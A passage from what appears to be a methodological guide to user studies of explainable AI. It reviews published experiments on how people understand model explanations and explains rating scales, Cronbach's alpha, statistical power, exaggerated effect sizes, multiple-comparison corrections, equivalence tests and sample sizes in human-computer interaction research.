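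Of the 75 participants, 44 saw such explanations and 31 did not. The 44 answered two questions about whether a forecast would contain a large error and one about how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast. They were right 84.1 percent of the time on each of the first two questions and 75.0 percent on the third, an average of 81.1 percent.

The researchers had planned to ask the control group the same questions, but pilot participants found them confusing without the explanations. Instead, the control group saw the inputs and the outcome, and said whether these were enough to work out why the forecast was or wasn't badly wrong.

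The only baseline for the 81.1 percent is therefore guessing, which would give 50 percent on the first two questions. Participants could also see the table as they answered. They could check whether each value fell inside its range without understanding how the model worked, so the score mainly shows that they could read the table.

Both groups did rate four statements. People who had seen explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why the model makes large errors, but the groups did not differ significantly in trust, support for using the model or opinion of its outputs. So the only evidence that explanations improved understanding over no explanations is self-reported. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one because Lucic and colleagues recruited the explanation group before the control group.

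A test question works in every condition if it is about the model rather than the explanation and all participants answer it from the same information. The loan experiment meets both requirements if all participants predict the new decisions with no explanations on the screen.

### A test of five admissions interfaces

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed questions that all their participants could attempt. They built a model that sorted applicants to an American master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept. The model was linear, meaning it added up weighted attributes such as test scores, and they trained it on 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had classified by hand.

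The four explanation interfaces were the combinations of two choices, white-box or black-box and interactive or static. The white-box interfaces had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while the black-box interfaces showed only the applicant's attributes and the decision. In the interactive interfaces, users could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update. In the static ones, they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. The control condition was a web page that listed the attributes the model considered.

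In August 2018 the researchers recruited 202 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to the five conditions. Three failed an attention check, which left 199. Each person received $2 and could earn up to $3 more for correct answers to 12 questions:

- Four questions asked which change would help an applicant more, such as raising the verbal or the quantitative score on the entrance exam from 150 to 165.
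- Five asked participants to predict the model's decision or pick the applicant with the best chance.
- Three asked what would happen if an "unnamed attribute" increased. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of these attributes so that nobody could answer from general beliefs about admissions.

Participants also rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the control condition.

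| Condition | Correct answers (out of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1–7) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Black-box static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| White-box static | 6.0* | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Black-box interactive | 6.9* | 5.3* | 10.0* |
| White-box interactive | 7.5* | 5.4* | 11.9* |

Interactive interfaces improved both test scores and self-rated understanding, but people who used them took more than twice as long as the control group. Trust in the model did not differ significantly between conditions.

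Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces improved objective understanding, but their results show no significant gain for the black-box static one. They also report that interactive interfaces led to about two more correct answers than static ones, and white-box interfaces to about one more than black-box ones. The averages in the table give smaller differences of about 1.6 and 0.7 answers. The larger figures seem to come from a regression that counted the control group as black-box static users, which lowered the baseline.

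The benefit of interactivity has another possible explanation. The researchers describe the recorded time as that spent using the interfaces to answer the quiz. If participants could still use the tool during the quiz, those with an interactive version could enter an applicant's details and see the model's decision. That would be an advantage of the tool, but it would not mean that participants had learned how the model works.

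Some participants also wrote that they could not fully trust an algorithm that gave so much weight to variables with hidden names. Every condition included these variables, so they don't bias the comparison, but they may have lowered trust in all conditions.

### Testing people before and after

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) handled prior beliefs by testing participants twice. Their model, a random forest, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first classified a set of people by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they guessed the outcome for a person, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and then guessed again for a slightly altered version of that person. In the final test, they predicted without help how the model would classify the people from the first test.

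Participants in the dialogue condition chose questions from a fixed list, such as which attributes had the biggest impact or what would switch the prediction, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Participants in the static condition got a written report containing all the answers at once. The dialogue group therefore had access to no more information than the static group, unlike the interactive groups in the admissions experiment.

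The two groups did not differ significantly on the first test (p = 0.27), but the dialogue group did better on the final one (p = 0.004). The groups also did not differ significantly in self-reported understanding, confidence or performance on the short tests during the learning phase.

Mindlin and colleagues criticise the admissions experiment for not measuring intuition first. The omission matters little, because random assignment gives each condition a similar mix of prior beliefs, and the control group's 4.6 correct answers show how well people score using those beliefs. A first test would still let researchers measure how much each person gained and compare the conditions more precisely by adjusting for starting scores.

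Exclusions are a bigger concern. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed 107 of them, 53 in the dialogue group and 54 in the static group. One of their filters dropped people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", an irrelevant attribute included as an attention check. But a person who cites it may have paid attention and misunderstood the model. If one interface caused more of these mistakes, excluding those people would have made it look more effective than it was.

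Their pilot study, with 80 computer science students, shows how a prediction test can measure memory and medical knowledge instead of understanding. The pilot model used medical data, and the students struggled to remember numerical thresholds from one case to the next. Some searched online for the meaning of medical terms. To reduce both problems, the researchers switched to income data, which has mostly familiar categories.

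### Confident misreadings

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease: a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, and the model's own structure. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100.

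Only one of the two statements could be settled from the explanation. For instance, a feature-importance chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index (BMI) and insulin overall, but not whether raising them would increase or decrease the predicted risk. For the statement that raising them would increase the predicted risk, the correct answer was therefore "cannot infer".

When the explanation contained the answer, 85 percent of participants got it right with the map and 68 percent with the feature-importance chart, but only 53 percent with the counterfactual and 50 percent with the model's structure. When it did not, the best result was 39 percent, for counterfactuals, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. The map and the feature-importance chart, which people read most accurately, were also among the explanations from which they most often drew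 answers that weren't there.

Participants who inferred more from an explanation than it supported were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was significant for feature importance and model structure, but not for the other two explanation types. For all four types, when the explanation gave enough information to answer the question, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

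These results probably overstate how often people misread explanations in practice. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Some may have picked true or false out of habit, because they are used to test questions that have an answer. Still, a test with only true and false statements would not have detected this kind of misreading.

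### Building a rating scale

Self-reported understanding seems simpler to measure because researchers can ask participants directly. Cheng and colleagues used one Likert item. A single item is quick, but a participant who hesitates between 5 and 6, or who reads "understand" in an unusual way, adds random error. A Likert scale combines several items on the same subject, usually by averaging them, so some of these errors cancel out.

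The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used Likert scale. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues defined satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. They drafted nine items covering qualities such as detail, completeness and usefulness, and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman's team removed the item about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. The 2023 version has seven items, which users rate from 1 to 5.

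Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of topics such as how cruise control works. They rated the good versions higher, with a large effect size (d = 1.5), though the p-value was just below 0.08. The bad versions were sparse and partly wrong, so the test did not show whether the scale can detect subtler differences. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that the scale was not designed for untrained users, and they built their own questionnaire.

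To check whether items belong together, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and a variance is a standard deviation squared. If people's answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum.

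Suppose a scale has five items, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of items has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total score is 15, with 5 from the items and 10 from the pairs. Cronbach's alpha is then 5/4 × (1 − 5/15), or about 0.83. Researchers often treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough.

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. With eight items, a correlation that high would normally give an alpha of about 0.95, so the two figures seem inconsistent.

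Alpha also rises when researchers add items of the same kind. Ten items that correlate with each other at 0.5 would have an alpha of 0.91. A researcher can therefore get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, one item was about whether the practice section prepared participants well for the test, and another about whether they felt well equipped for the test after practicing.

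Alpha can be high even when people disagree with each other. In the study of counterfactual metrics by Liedeker and colleagues, the five ratings each person gave an explanation had an alpha of 0.88, but agreement between raters was low. Each person tended to like or dislike an explanation as a whole, but people differed in which explanations they liked.

A high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a scale measures understanding. The items Baer and colleagues used were closely correlated and would have an alpha above 0.9, but participants' answers to them were only weakly related to test scores.

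Agreement bias can also raise alpha. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which makes their answers look consistent across items. Researchers can detect this by including a reversed item, such as "I could not tell why the model refused the applicant". Someone who agrees with both this and "I understand how the model decides" is probably not reading closely. The confusing item that Hoffman and colleagues dropped was the only reversed one in their scale, so a user who agrees with everything now gets the highest possible satisfaction score. Random assignment spreads people with this tendency across conditions, so agreement bias distorts a comparison between groups less than it distorts a claim that "80 percent of users understood the model".

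A ceiling effect makes interfaces harder to compare. If most of the control group already answers 6 or 7 on a seven-point item, a better interface has little room to raise the average, and two very different interfaces can look the same. Test scores have the same problem when the questions are too easy. A pilot study can reveal ceilings in time to change the questions.

### Numbers or ordered categories

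Researchers disagree about how to analyse Likert ratings. The answers to an item have an order, but the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Some researchers therefore hold that averaging the answers makes no sense and that only methods based on their order should be used. Others think averages usually work well enough. Xuan and colleagues defend their use of averages by citing Norman, who found that methods for numerical data are generally robust when applied to ratings, and Sullivan and Artino, who accept such methods for items with five or more categories.

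In a hypothetical study, two groups of 15 people rate the statement "I understand how the model decides" from 1 to 5.

| Number of people who answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| With counterfactuals | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The average is 2.8 without explanations and 3.6 with counterfactuals, a difference of 0.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 1.65). A t-test of this difference gives a p-value of 0.064.

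The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the ratings. Pairing each person in one group with each person in the other gives 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. The person with counterfactuals gave the higher rating in 134 pairs, and the two tied in 47. Counting each tie as half gives 157.5 out of 225, or 70 percent. This estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person with counterfactuals gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without explanations, where 50 percent means no tendency either way. The p-value is 0.057.

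Ordinal regression estimates an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people for whom it happens divided by the number for whom it doesn't. Nine people with counterfactuals answered 4 or 5 and six did not, so their odds were 1.5. Without explanations the odds were 4/11, or about 0.36, which makes the odds ratio about 4.1. Dividing the scale at the other three points gives ratios of 2.2, 4.3 and 3.5. The usual form of ordinal regression assumes that the true ratio is the same wherever the scale is divided, and uses all the data to estimate it. The estimate here is about 3.9, with a p-value of 0.045 from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits the data with and without a difference between the groups.

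The estimated advantage for counterfactuals is moderate under all three methods, but it is statistically significant at the 0.05 level under only one. A researcher who tried all three and reported only that one would have a significant result that depended as much on the choice of method as on the explanations. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the method before seeing the data.

The spacing between scale points hardly matters in this example. If "strongly agree" is scored as 6 instead of 5, the difference between the averages becomes 0.93 and the p-value 0.07, while the Mann-Whitney result stays the same. But suppose that everyone in one group answers 4, while in the other ten people answer 5 and five answer 1. The first group has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.7, but if each person in one group is paired with each person in the other, the second group's member gives the higher rating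 in two thirds of the pairs. Scoring "strongly agree" as 6 raises the second group's average to 4.3, above the first group's. A researcher who plots the answers will notice this split, which matters more to a designer than any of the test results.

Published studies use the whole range of methods. Cheng and colleagues analysed their single rating as a number. Mindlin and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test for their main result on objective understanding, and their figures imply that a randomly chosen dialogue user outscored a randomly chosen static user about 65 percent of the time. Lucic and colleagues compared ratings with a chi-squared test, which loses useful information because it ignores the order of the answers. The dispute matters less when researchers average several items into a scale, because the combined score has many more possible values. Researchers who test several separate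 outcomes still need to correct for multiple comparisons.

### Why people misjudge what they have learned

People may misjudge what they have learned because of the illusion of explanatory depth, which Kölmel and colleagues suspected among their participants. In the original research, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

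Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. According to the summary by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had seen explanations of individual predictions rated their own understanding lower after a test on the model. The illusion mainly affected people without expertise in the subject. Xuan and colleagues add that participants drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases.

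A drop in ratings after a test is consistent with an illusion of understanding, but a hard test can also lower the ratings of people who had judged their understanding correctly. Comparing ratings with test scores gives better evidence. The over-reading experiment made this comparison and found misplaced confidence, though not for every type of explanation. The highlighting experiment by Baer and colleagues also found misplaced confidence. In the slider study by Kölmel and colleagues, self-reported understanding differed between conditions, but test scores did not differ significantly.

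People can also underrate themselves. In the admissions experiment, white-box interfaces raised test scores but not self-reported understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made users aware of how complex the model was, or that the extra mental work reduced their confidence. They also found that people with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score significantly higher. Self-ratings therefore depend partly on the person and on how difficult the material looks.

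Feedback can affect ratings too, because people may judge an explanation by their own results. In the pension experiment, participants saw their errors after every answer and filled in the survey at the end. Those with smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). Satisfaction with the software assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07).

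The same problem affects a study that seems to support ratings. Silva and colleagues had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual assistant, in seven conditions with different explanations and one without any. Their questionnaire measured transparency, usability and how well users could simulate the assistant, with alphas of 0.81 to 0.83. People who gave higher ratings also performed better (p = 0.01). But participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, so those who were doing well may have rated the assistant higher because they partly credited it for their score.

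Researchers can reduce this influence by asking for ratings before the test and withholding feedback until the end. Asking for ratings again after the test, as Chromik and colleagues did, shows how much the questions changed them.

### What ratings add

These problems arise when researchers use a rating in place of a test. Satisfaction and effort also matter in themselves, and participants are the best source on both. A customer who finds the bank's explanation tiresome may close the page before learning anything from it, whereas a participant in an experiment is paid to continue. In the slider study, test scores alone would not have shown the frustration of people who had to operate the controls themselves.

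Ratings can also help designers decide whether to add or remove detail, which they could not determine from a low test score. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which more complex explanations left users less satisfied. But explanations can also be too simple. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated the complexity of counterfactuals in 30 scenarios from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex). The most satisfying explanations clustered near zero, and unsatisfying ones were more common at both ends.

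## What thirty participants can and cannot show

Many laboratory experiments have about 30 participants, or 15 in each of two groups. Researchers often choose this number more from habit than from calculation. When the psychologist Daniel Lakens started his doctorate in 2005, between-subjects studies commonly had 15 people per condition. Lakens recalls in *Sample Size Justification* that nobody was sure why, but people trusted that the literature contained a reason.

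### How often 15 people per group are enough

Suppose the loan experiment had 15 people with counterfactuals and 15 without, instead of 40 in each group, and the scores still had a standard deviation of 4 correct answers out of 20. The researcher compares the groups with a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. The test is two-sided, meaning that a large difference in either direction counts. With 15 people per group, the p-value falls below 0.05 when the ratio is above 2.05 or below −2.05. In terms of Cohen's d, the threshold is

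2.05 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.75

so one group has to beat the other by about three questions out of 20. Perugini, Gambarota and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values*, call this threshold the critical effect size. They recommend reporting it when researchers have not planned their sample size in advance.

If the true effect is smaller than the threshold, the result will be significant only when chance raises the observed difference above it. The table shows how often that happens and how many people each group would need for 80 percent power.

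| True effect (Cohen's d) | Extra correct answers out of 20 | Power with 15 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% | 394 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 18.5% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 26% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 56% | 26 |
| 1.06 | 4.2 | 80% | 15 |

The last column is approximately 16/d², so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The 80 percent target comes from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who considered a false positive about four times as serious as a missed effect. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, that allows a 20 percent risk of a miss. Cohen hoped researchers would ignore his convention whenever they had a better reason to choose another figure.

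An effect of 1.06 is very large for an explanation interface. Even the difference between fully correct and 70 percent correct highlighting in the experiment by Baer and colleagues was only 0.76. An experiment with 15 people per group would miss a true effect of that size almost half the time.

The confidence interval gives the same warning in another form. The standard error of Cohen's d is approximately

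SE(d) ≈ √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The first term reflects uncertainty about the two averages, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation. If the observed d is 0.5, the standard error is √(0.133 + 0.004) ≈ 0.37. The 95 percent interval is then 0.5 ± 0.73, or from about −0.2 to 1.2. The explanations could have made people slightly worse at predicting the model, or they could have helped enormously.

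If the two groups have the same average, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. To show how little this rules out, Lakens lists psychology findings with effects of about that size, such as that people become aggressive when provoked. If an explanation interface helped that much, the benefit would probably be obvious without an experiment. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take about 190 people per group.

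### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose counterfactuals truly improve scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and many laboratories run the experiment with 15 people per group. Fewer than one in five get a significant result in favour of the counterfactuals. With groups this small, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.75, so even the smallest significant estimate is nearly double the true effect. The significant estimates average close to 1.0, about 2.4 times the true effect.

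This can happen without any laboratory doing anything wrong. The average of all the laboratories' estimates would be close to 0.4. The exaggeration appears when journals publish, or readers remember, only the significant results.

Gelman and Carlin (*Beyond Power Calculations*, 2014) call such an overestimate a Type M error, for magnitude. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A Type S error, for sign, is a significant result in the wrong direction, such as evidence that counterfactuals confuse people when they actually help. The figures for two groups of 15 are as follows.

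| True effect (Cohen's d) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Under 1% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 1.06 | 1.2 | Almost none |

As a general guide, Gelman and Carlin say that serious exaggeration begins when power falls below 50 percent, and frequent sign errors when it falls below 10 percent. If an experiment with 30 people finds a significant effect, the direction is therefore likely to be right unless the true effect is very small, but the reported size is much less reliable.

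Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 American survey respondents, in which 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on births has mostly found differences of around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 percentage points, a statistically significant estimate from a study this size would be 25 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time.

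This calculation needs a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Outside estimates are hard to find for a new type of interface, so researchers can repeat the calculation with several values, as in the table above.

In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and several colleagues argue that the method helps little in designing studies or interpreting results. They would rather warn readers about inflated estimates by reporting the critical effect size or an estimate corrected for bias, and deal with effects too small to matter by testing whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens (2025) also pointed to Gelman's remark that he would not typically use the method in his own work. Gelman replied that he seldom needs it because he rarely selects results by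 significance, but that he still recommends it to researchers who do.

Both sides agree that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effects. For a reader of a 30-person experiment, the critical effect size is easier to use than the exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. If only differences above 0.75 could have been significant, a published d of 0.8 does little to distinguish a true effect of 0.8 from one of 0.3. The exaggeration ratio adds an estimate of how far off the published figure might be.

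### The cost of many outcomes

Recording another outcome costs little once a participant is in the laboratory, so small studies often measure understanding, trust, satisfaction, workload and time together. Each test at the 0.05 level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is no true difference. With ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

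Outcomes measured on the same people are usually correlated, since someone who trusts a system also tends to be satisfied with it. This somewhat lowers the chance of getting at least one false positive across the outcomes, but that chance usually stays well above 5 percent. In a study with 15 people per group, a false positive also looks like a large effect, because the observed difference has to be at least 0.75 standard deviations to be significant.

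The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for each. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer true effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is below that threshold, the researcher compares the next p-value with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on. When a p-value is above its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant. Here is an invented example with four outcomes.

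| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Satisfaction | 0.015 | 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167 | Significant |
| Trust | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant; stop |
| Time taken | 0.200 | – | Not significant |

Without a correction, three of the four results would be significant. With Bonferroni, only the first would be, because the threshold for every test would be 0.0125 and the p-value for satisfaction is above that. The Holm correction can relax the threshold after each significant result because fewer tests remain that could produce the first false positive. It keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 percent or less, even when the outcomes are related.

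In the slider experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, the result for self-reported understanding (p of about 0.04) would not have remained significant under the Holm correction. A p-value that high could pass only at the last step, after all twelve other outcomes had passed, and several of those were not significant.

Corrections also reduce power, which is already low in small studies. With 15 people per group and a true effect of 0.8, power falls from 56 percent at the 0.05 threshold to about 33 percent at 0.0125. Researchers can avoid this loss by naming one primary outcome before they see the data. The loan researchers might choose the number of correct predictions, test it at 0.05, and base their main conclusion on it. They could still report trust and satisfaction as secondary outcomes, with confidence intervals, and describe any surprising differences as ideas for the next study.

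Preregistration lets readers check that researchers chose the primary outcome in advance. The researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they collect data. A useful plan for the loan experiment would name the primary outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test. If it said only that the researchers would "measure understanding", they could still choose between the prediction score and the self-ratings afterwards. Researchers may depart from the plan for good reasons, such as finding that a question has two right answers, but readers can then see the change and judge it. Preregistration does not increase statistical power, so a preregistered study with 15 people per group will still miss most moderate effects.

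Researchers should also state in the plan when they will stop collecting data. If they test at 0.05 halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8 percent. Sequential designs allow such interim tests by setting stricter thresholds in advance. Lakens recommends these designs when the effect size is very uncertain, because researchers can stop early if the effect is large and continue if it is not.

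### What to do with a null result

A study with 15 people per group will probably produce a null result if the true effect is below about 0.75 standard deviations, so researchers should report the confidence interval with any null result. If participants who see counterfactual explanations average 0.6 more correct answers than the control group, the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.4 to +3.6 answers, and anyone deciding whether to build the interface can see that the experiment hardly narrowed down the size of the effect.

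For an equivalence test, researchers first state the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The common procedure, called TOST, then uses two one-sided t-tests to check whether the data rule out differences at least that large in each direction. Where M₁ and M₂ are the group averages, Δ is the smallest effect of interest and SE is the standard error of the difference between the averages, the two tests are

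t_L = (M₁ − M₂ + Δ) / SE

t_U = (M₁ − M₂ − Δ) / SE

The first one-sided test checks whether the difference is above −Δ, and the second checks whether it is below +Δ. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both results are significant. This is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, works through an imaginary experiment with 15 people per group. The researchers tire one group by making them carry heavy boxes and hope to show that this did not affect their mood. The tired group rates its positive mood at 4.55 on average and the control group at 4.87, with p = 0.42. The researchers consider differences of less than half a point unimportant. With a standard error of 0.39, the two tests give

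t_L = (−0.32 + 0.5) / 0.39 ≈ 0.46, p = 0.33

t_U = (−0.32 − 0.5) / 0.39 ≈ −2.08, p = 0.02

The experiment did not show a difference in mood. The data rule out an improvement of half a point or more, but not a decline of that size, so an important difference is still possible.

The equivalence test would have failed even if both groups had reported the same average mood, because with this standard error the 90 percent interval extends 0.67 points on either side of the observed difference, which is wider than the half-point margin. In general, two groups of 15 cannot establish equivalence within a margin smaller than about 0.62 standard deviations, which is two and a half questions out of 20 in the loan experiment. A researcher who expects to show that two explanation interfaces work equally well should do this calculation before recruiting anyone.

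With 200 people per group and the same averages, both Lakens's equivalence test (p = 0.048) and the ordinary test (p = 0.003) are significant. The boxes lowered people's mood, but by less than the half point that the researchers had decided would matter. A difference can therefore be statistically significant but too small to matter, and this happens more often in larger studies.

After a null result, reviewers sometimes also ask for the observed power, which is how often a study of the same size would detect the effect if the effect in the data were the true one. In the mood example, it is about 12 percent. Such a low figure can seem to show that the study was too small to find a real effect, and Gelman and Carlin note that researchers often use observed power to excuse results that are not significant.

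But observed power adds no information to the p-value. For a test based on the normal distribution, a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power of 50 percent, because if the true effect were right at the threshold, half of all estimates would fall below it. A higher p-value always gives a lower observed power, so every null result from such a test seems to come from a study with low power, even when there is no effect. Lakens advises researchers to refuse the request and instead report the power for a range of effects that would matter, as in the table for 15 people per group.

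### Where sample sizes come from

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction, and found 560 user studies that reported their sample size. The most common size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants.

These figures include interviews and usability tests, which do not usually need statistical power. After Caine removed extreme values, between-subjects experiments averaged 26 participants in person and 236 remotely. An experiment with 26 people in two equal groups has about a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations and a 23 percent chance of detecting one of 0.5.

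Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used GPT-4o to extract statistics from 1,692 CHI papers with quantitative results, published from 2019 to 2023, and found usable effect sizes in 599. The median sample was 50 people for between-groups designs and 28.5 for within-groups designs. These figures include online studies, whereas Caine's 2014 average of 26 covers only in-person experiments, so the comparison does not show that experiments have doubled in size. Sample sizes vary greatly by topic. The between-groups median was 244 in security and privacy research and 24 in mixed and augmented reality, where each participant needs special equipment.

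Ortloff and colleagues wanted to give researchers a better guide to effect sizes than Cohen's general labels. They divided the effects reported at CHI into thirds by size and took the median of each third, giving more weight to larger samples.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's general guideline (d) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CHI, between-groups designs (d) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
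| Power with 25 people per group for the CHI value | about 12% | 33% | 97% |

An experiment of median size, split into two equal groups, will almost always detect an effect that is large by CHI standards but will miss a medium effect two times out of three. An experiment with two groups of 15 would detect the large effect about 82 percent of the time.

The CHI values are probably too high. Across the between-groups papers, smaller samples went with larger effects (r = −0.29), as would happen if significant results were selected. The pattern could also arise because researchers who expect a large effect have less reason to recruit many people. In a check against 25 papers, the language model used for extraction missed 42 of 130 relevant effect sizes, although it invented none. Ortloff and colleagues suggest using the values as a starting point for planning, with a margin for inflation in areas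 that have few papers. Lakens sees little use in planning a study around the typical effect in a field, because effects within a field differ so much.

Few researchers at CHI have based their sample sizes on power. Ortloff and colleagues cite Eiselmayer and others, who found a power analysis in only 5 of 519 experimental papers. When researchers do calculate power, they often take the expected effect from an earlier small study, so they plan around an exaggerated effect. If a pilot with 15 people per group finds a just significant d of 0.75, the standard calculation gives a sample of 29 people per group for the main study. If the true effect is 0.4, the main study has only about 32 percent power.

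Lakens gives an example with three groups of 15 people. Based on the published effect, 17 people per group would be enough for 80 percent power. Correcting the effect on the assumption that journals publish only significant results raises that number to 73. If that assumption holds, a study planned from the published effect would have far too few participants.

A pilot is still useful for finding confusing questions, ceiling effects and software faults, but readers often can't tell what it contributed. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"?* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) analysed 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot study and found that only 22.3 percent gave detailed results from it. This percentage is a rough estimate, because a language model classified the papers and a manual check found many errors in how it had sorted them by structure.

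Lakens considers the smallest effect of interest the strongest basis for choosing a sample size. If the bank would adopt the explanations for an improvement of one correct answer out of 20, the effect to plan for is 1/4 = 0.25, and 80 percent power requires about 250 people per group. If only an improvement of three answers would justify the cost of the interface, 29 per group would be enough. Neither calculation requires a guess about how well the explanations work.

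A doctoral student who can pay only 30 people does not have this choice. Lakens regards limited resources as a legitimate reason for a sample size, if researchers say so and report what effects the study could have detected. Researchers can also raise power without recruiting more people. A one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, raises the power for a true effect of 0.8 from 56 to about 69 percent. But the study can then no longer establish harm, and explanations sometimes make people perform worse. Giving participants a longer or clearer test reduces the random error in each score, and having each participant use every condition often raises power much more.

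### What small studies do well

Each additional participant adds some information to a study, though less as the sample grows, so no particular number of participants makes a study valid. Reviewers at CHI often reject papers because the sample "is too small". Caine calls this the sample size fallacy when they give no further reason. The fallacy is to assume that a study becomes valid at some fixed number. A reviewer can reasonably object that 30 people are too few to detect an effect size of 0.5 with confidence, but not that they are too few for any purpose.

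Sometimes few suitable people are available. Caine's examples are astronauts, who are rare, and surgeons, who have little time. A bank may learn more from an experiment with 12 loan officers than from one with 300 online volunteers, if loan officers read explanations differently from other people. The small sample still produces a wide interval, but the estimate is for loan officers, the group the bank needs to know about.

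Small samples can reveal large effects. In the nutrition app study by Eiband and colleagues, two of the ten people without explanations trusted the algorithm, compared with all ten who had real ones. If explanations made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0007. The study could not measure the effect precisely, but it gave strong evidence that there was one. Among the ten people given placebic explanations, nine trusted the algorithm. Groups of ten are far too small for a difference of one person to show whether real explanations produced more trust than placebic ones.

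Finding faults in an interface requires fewer people than comparing two interfaces, because a fault needs to appear only once for a designer to notice it. If a fault affects a proportion p of users, the probability that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

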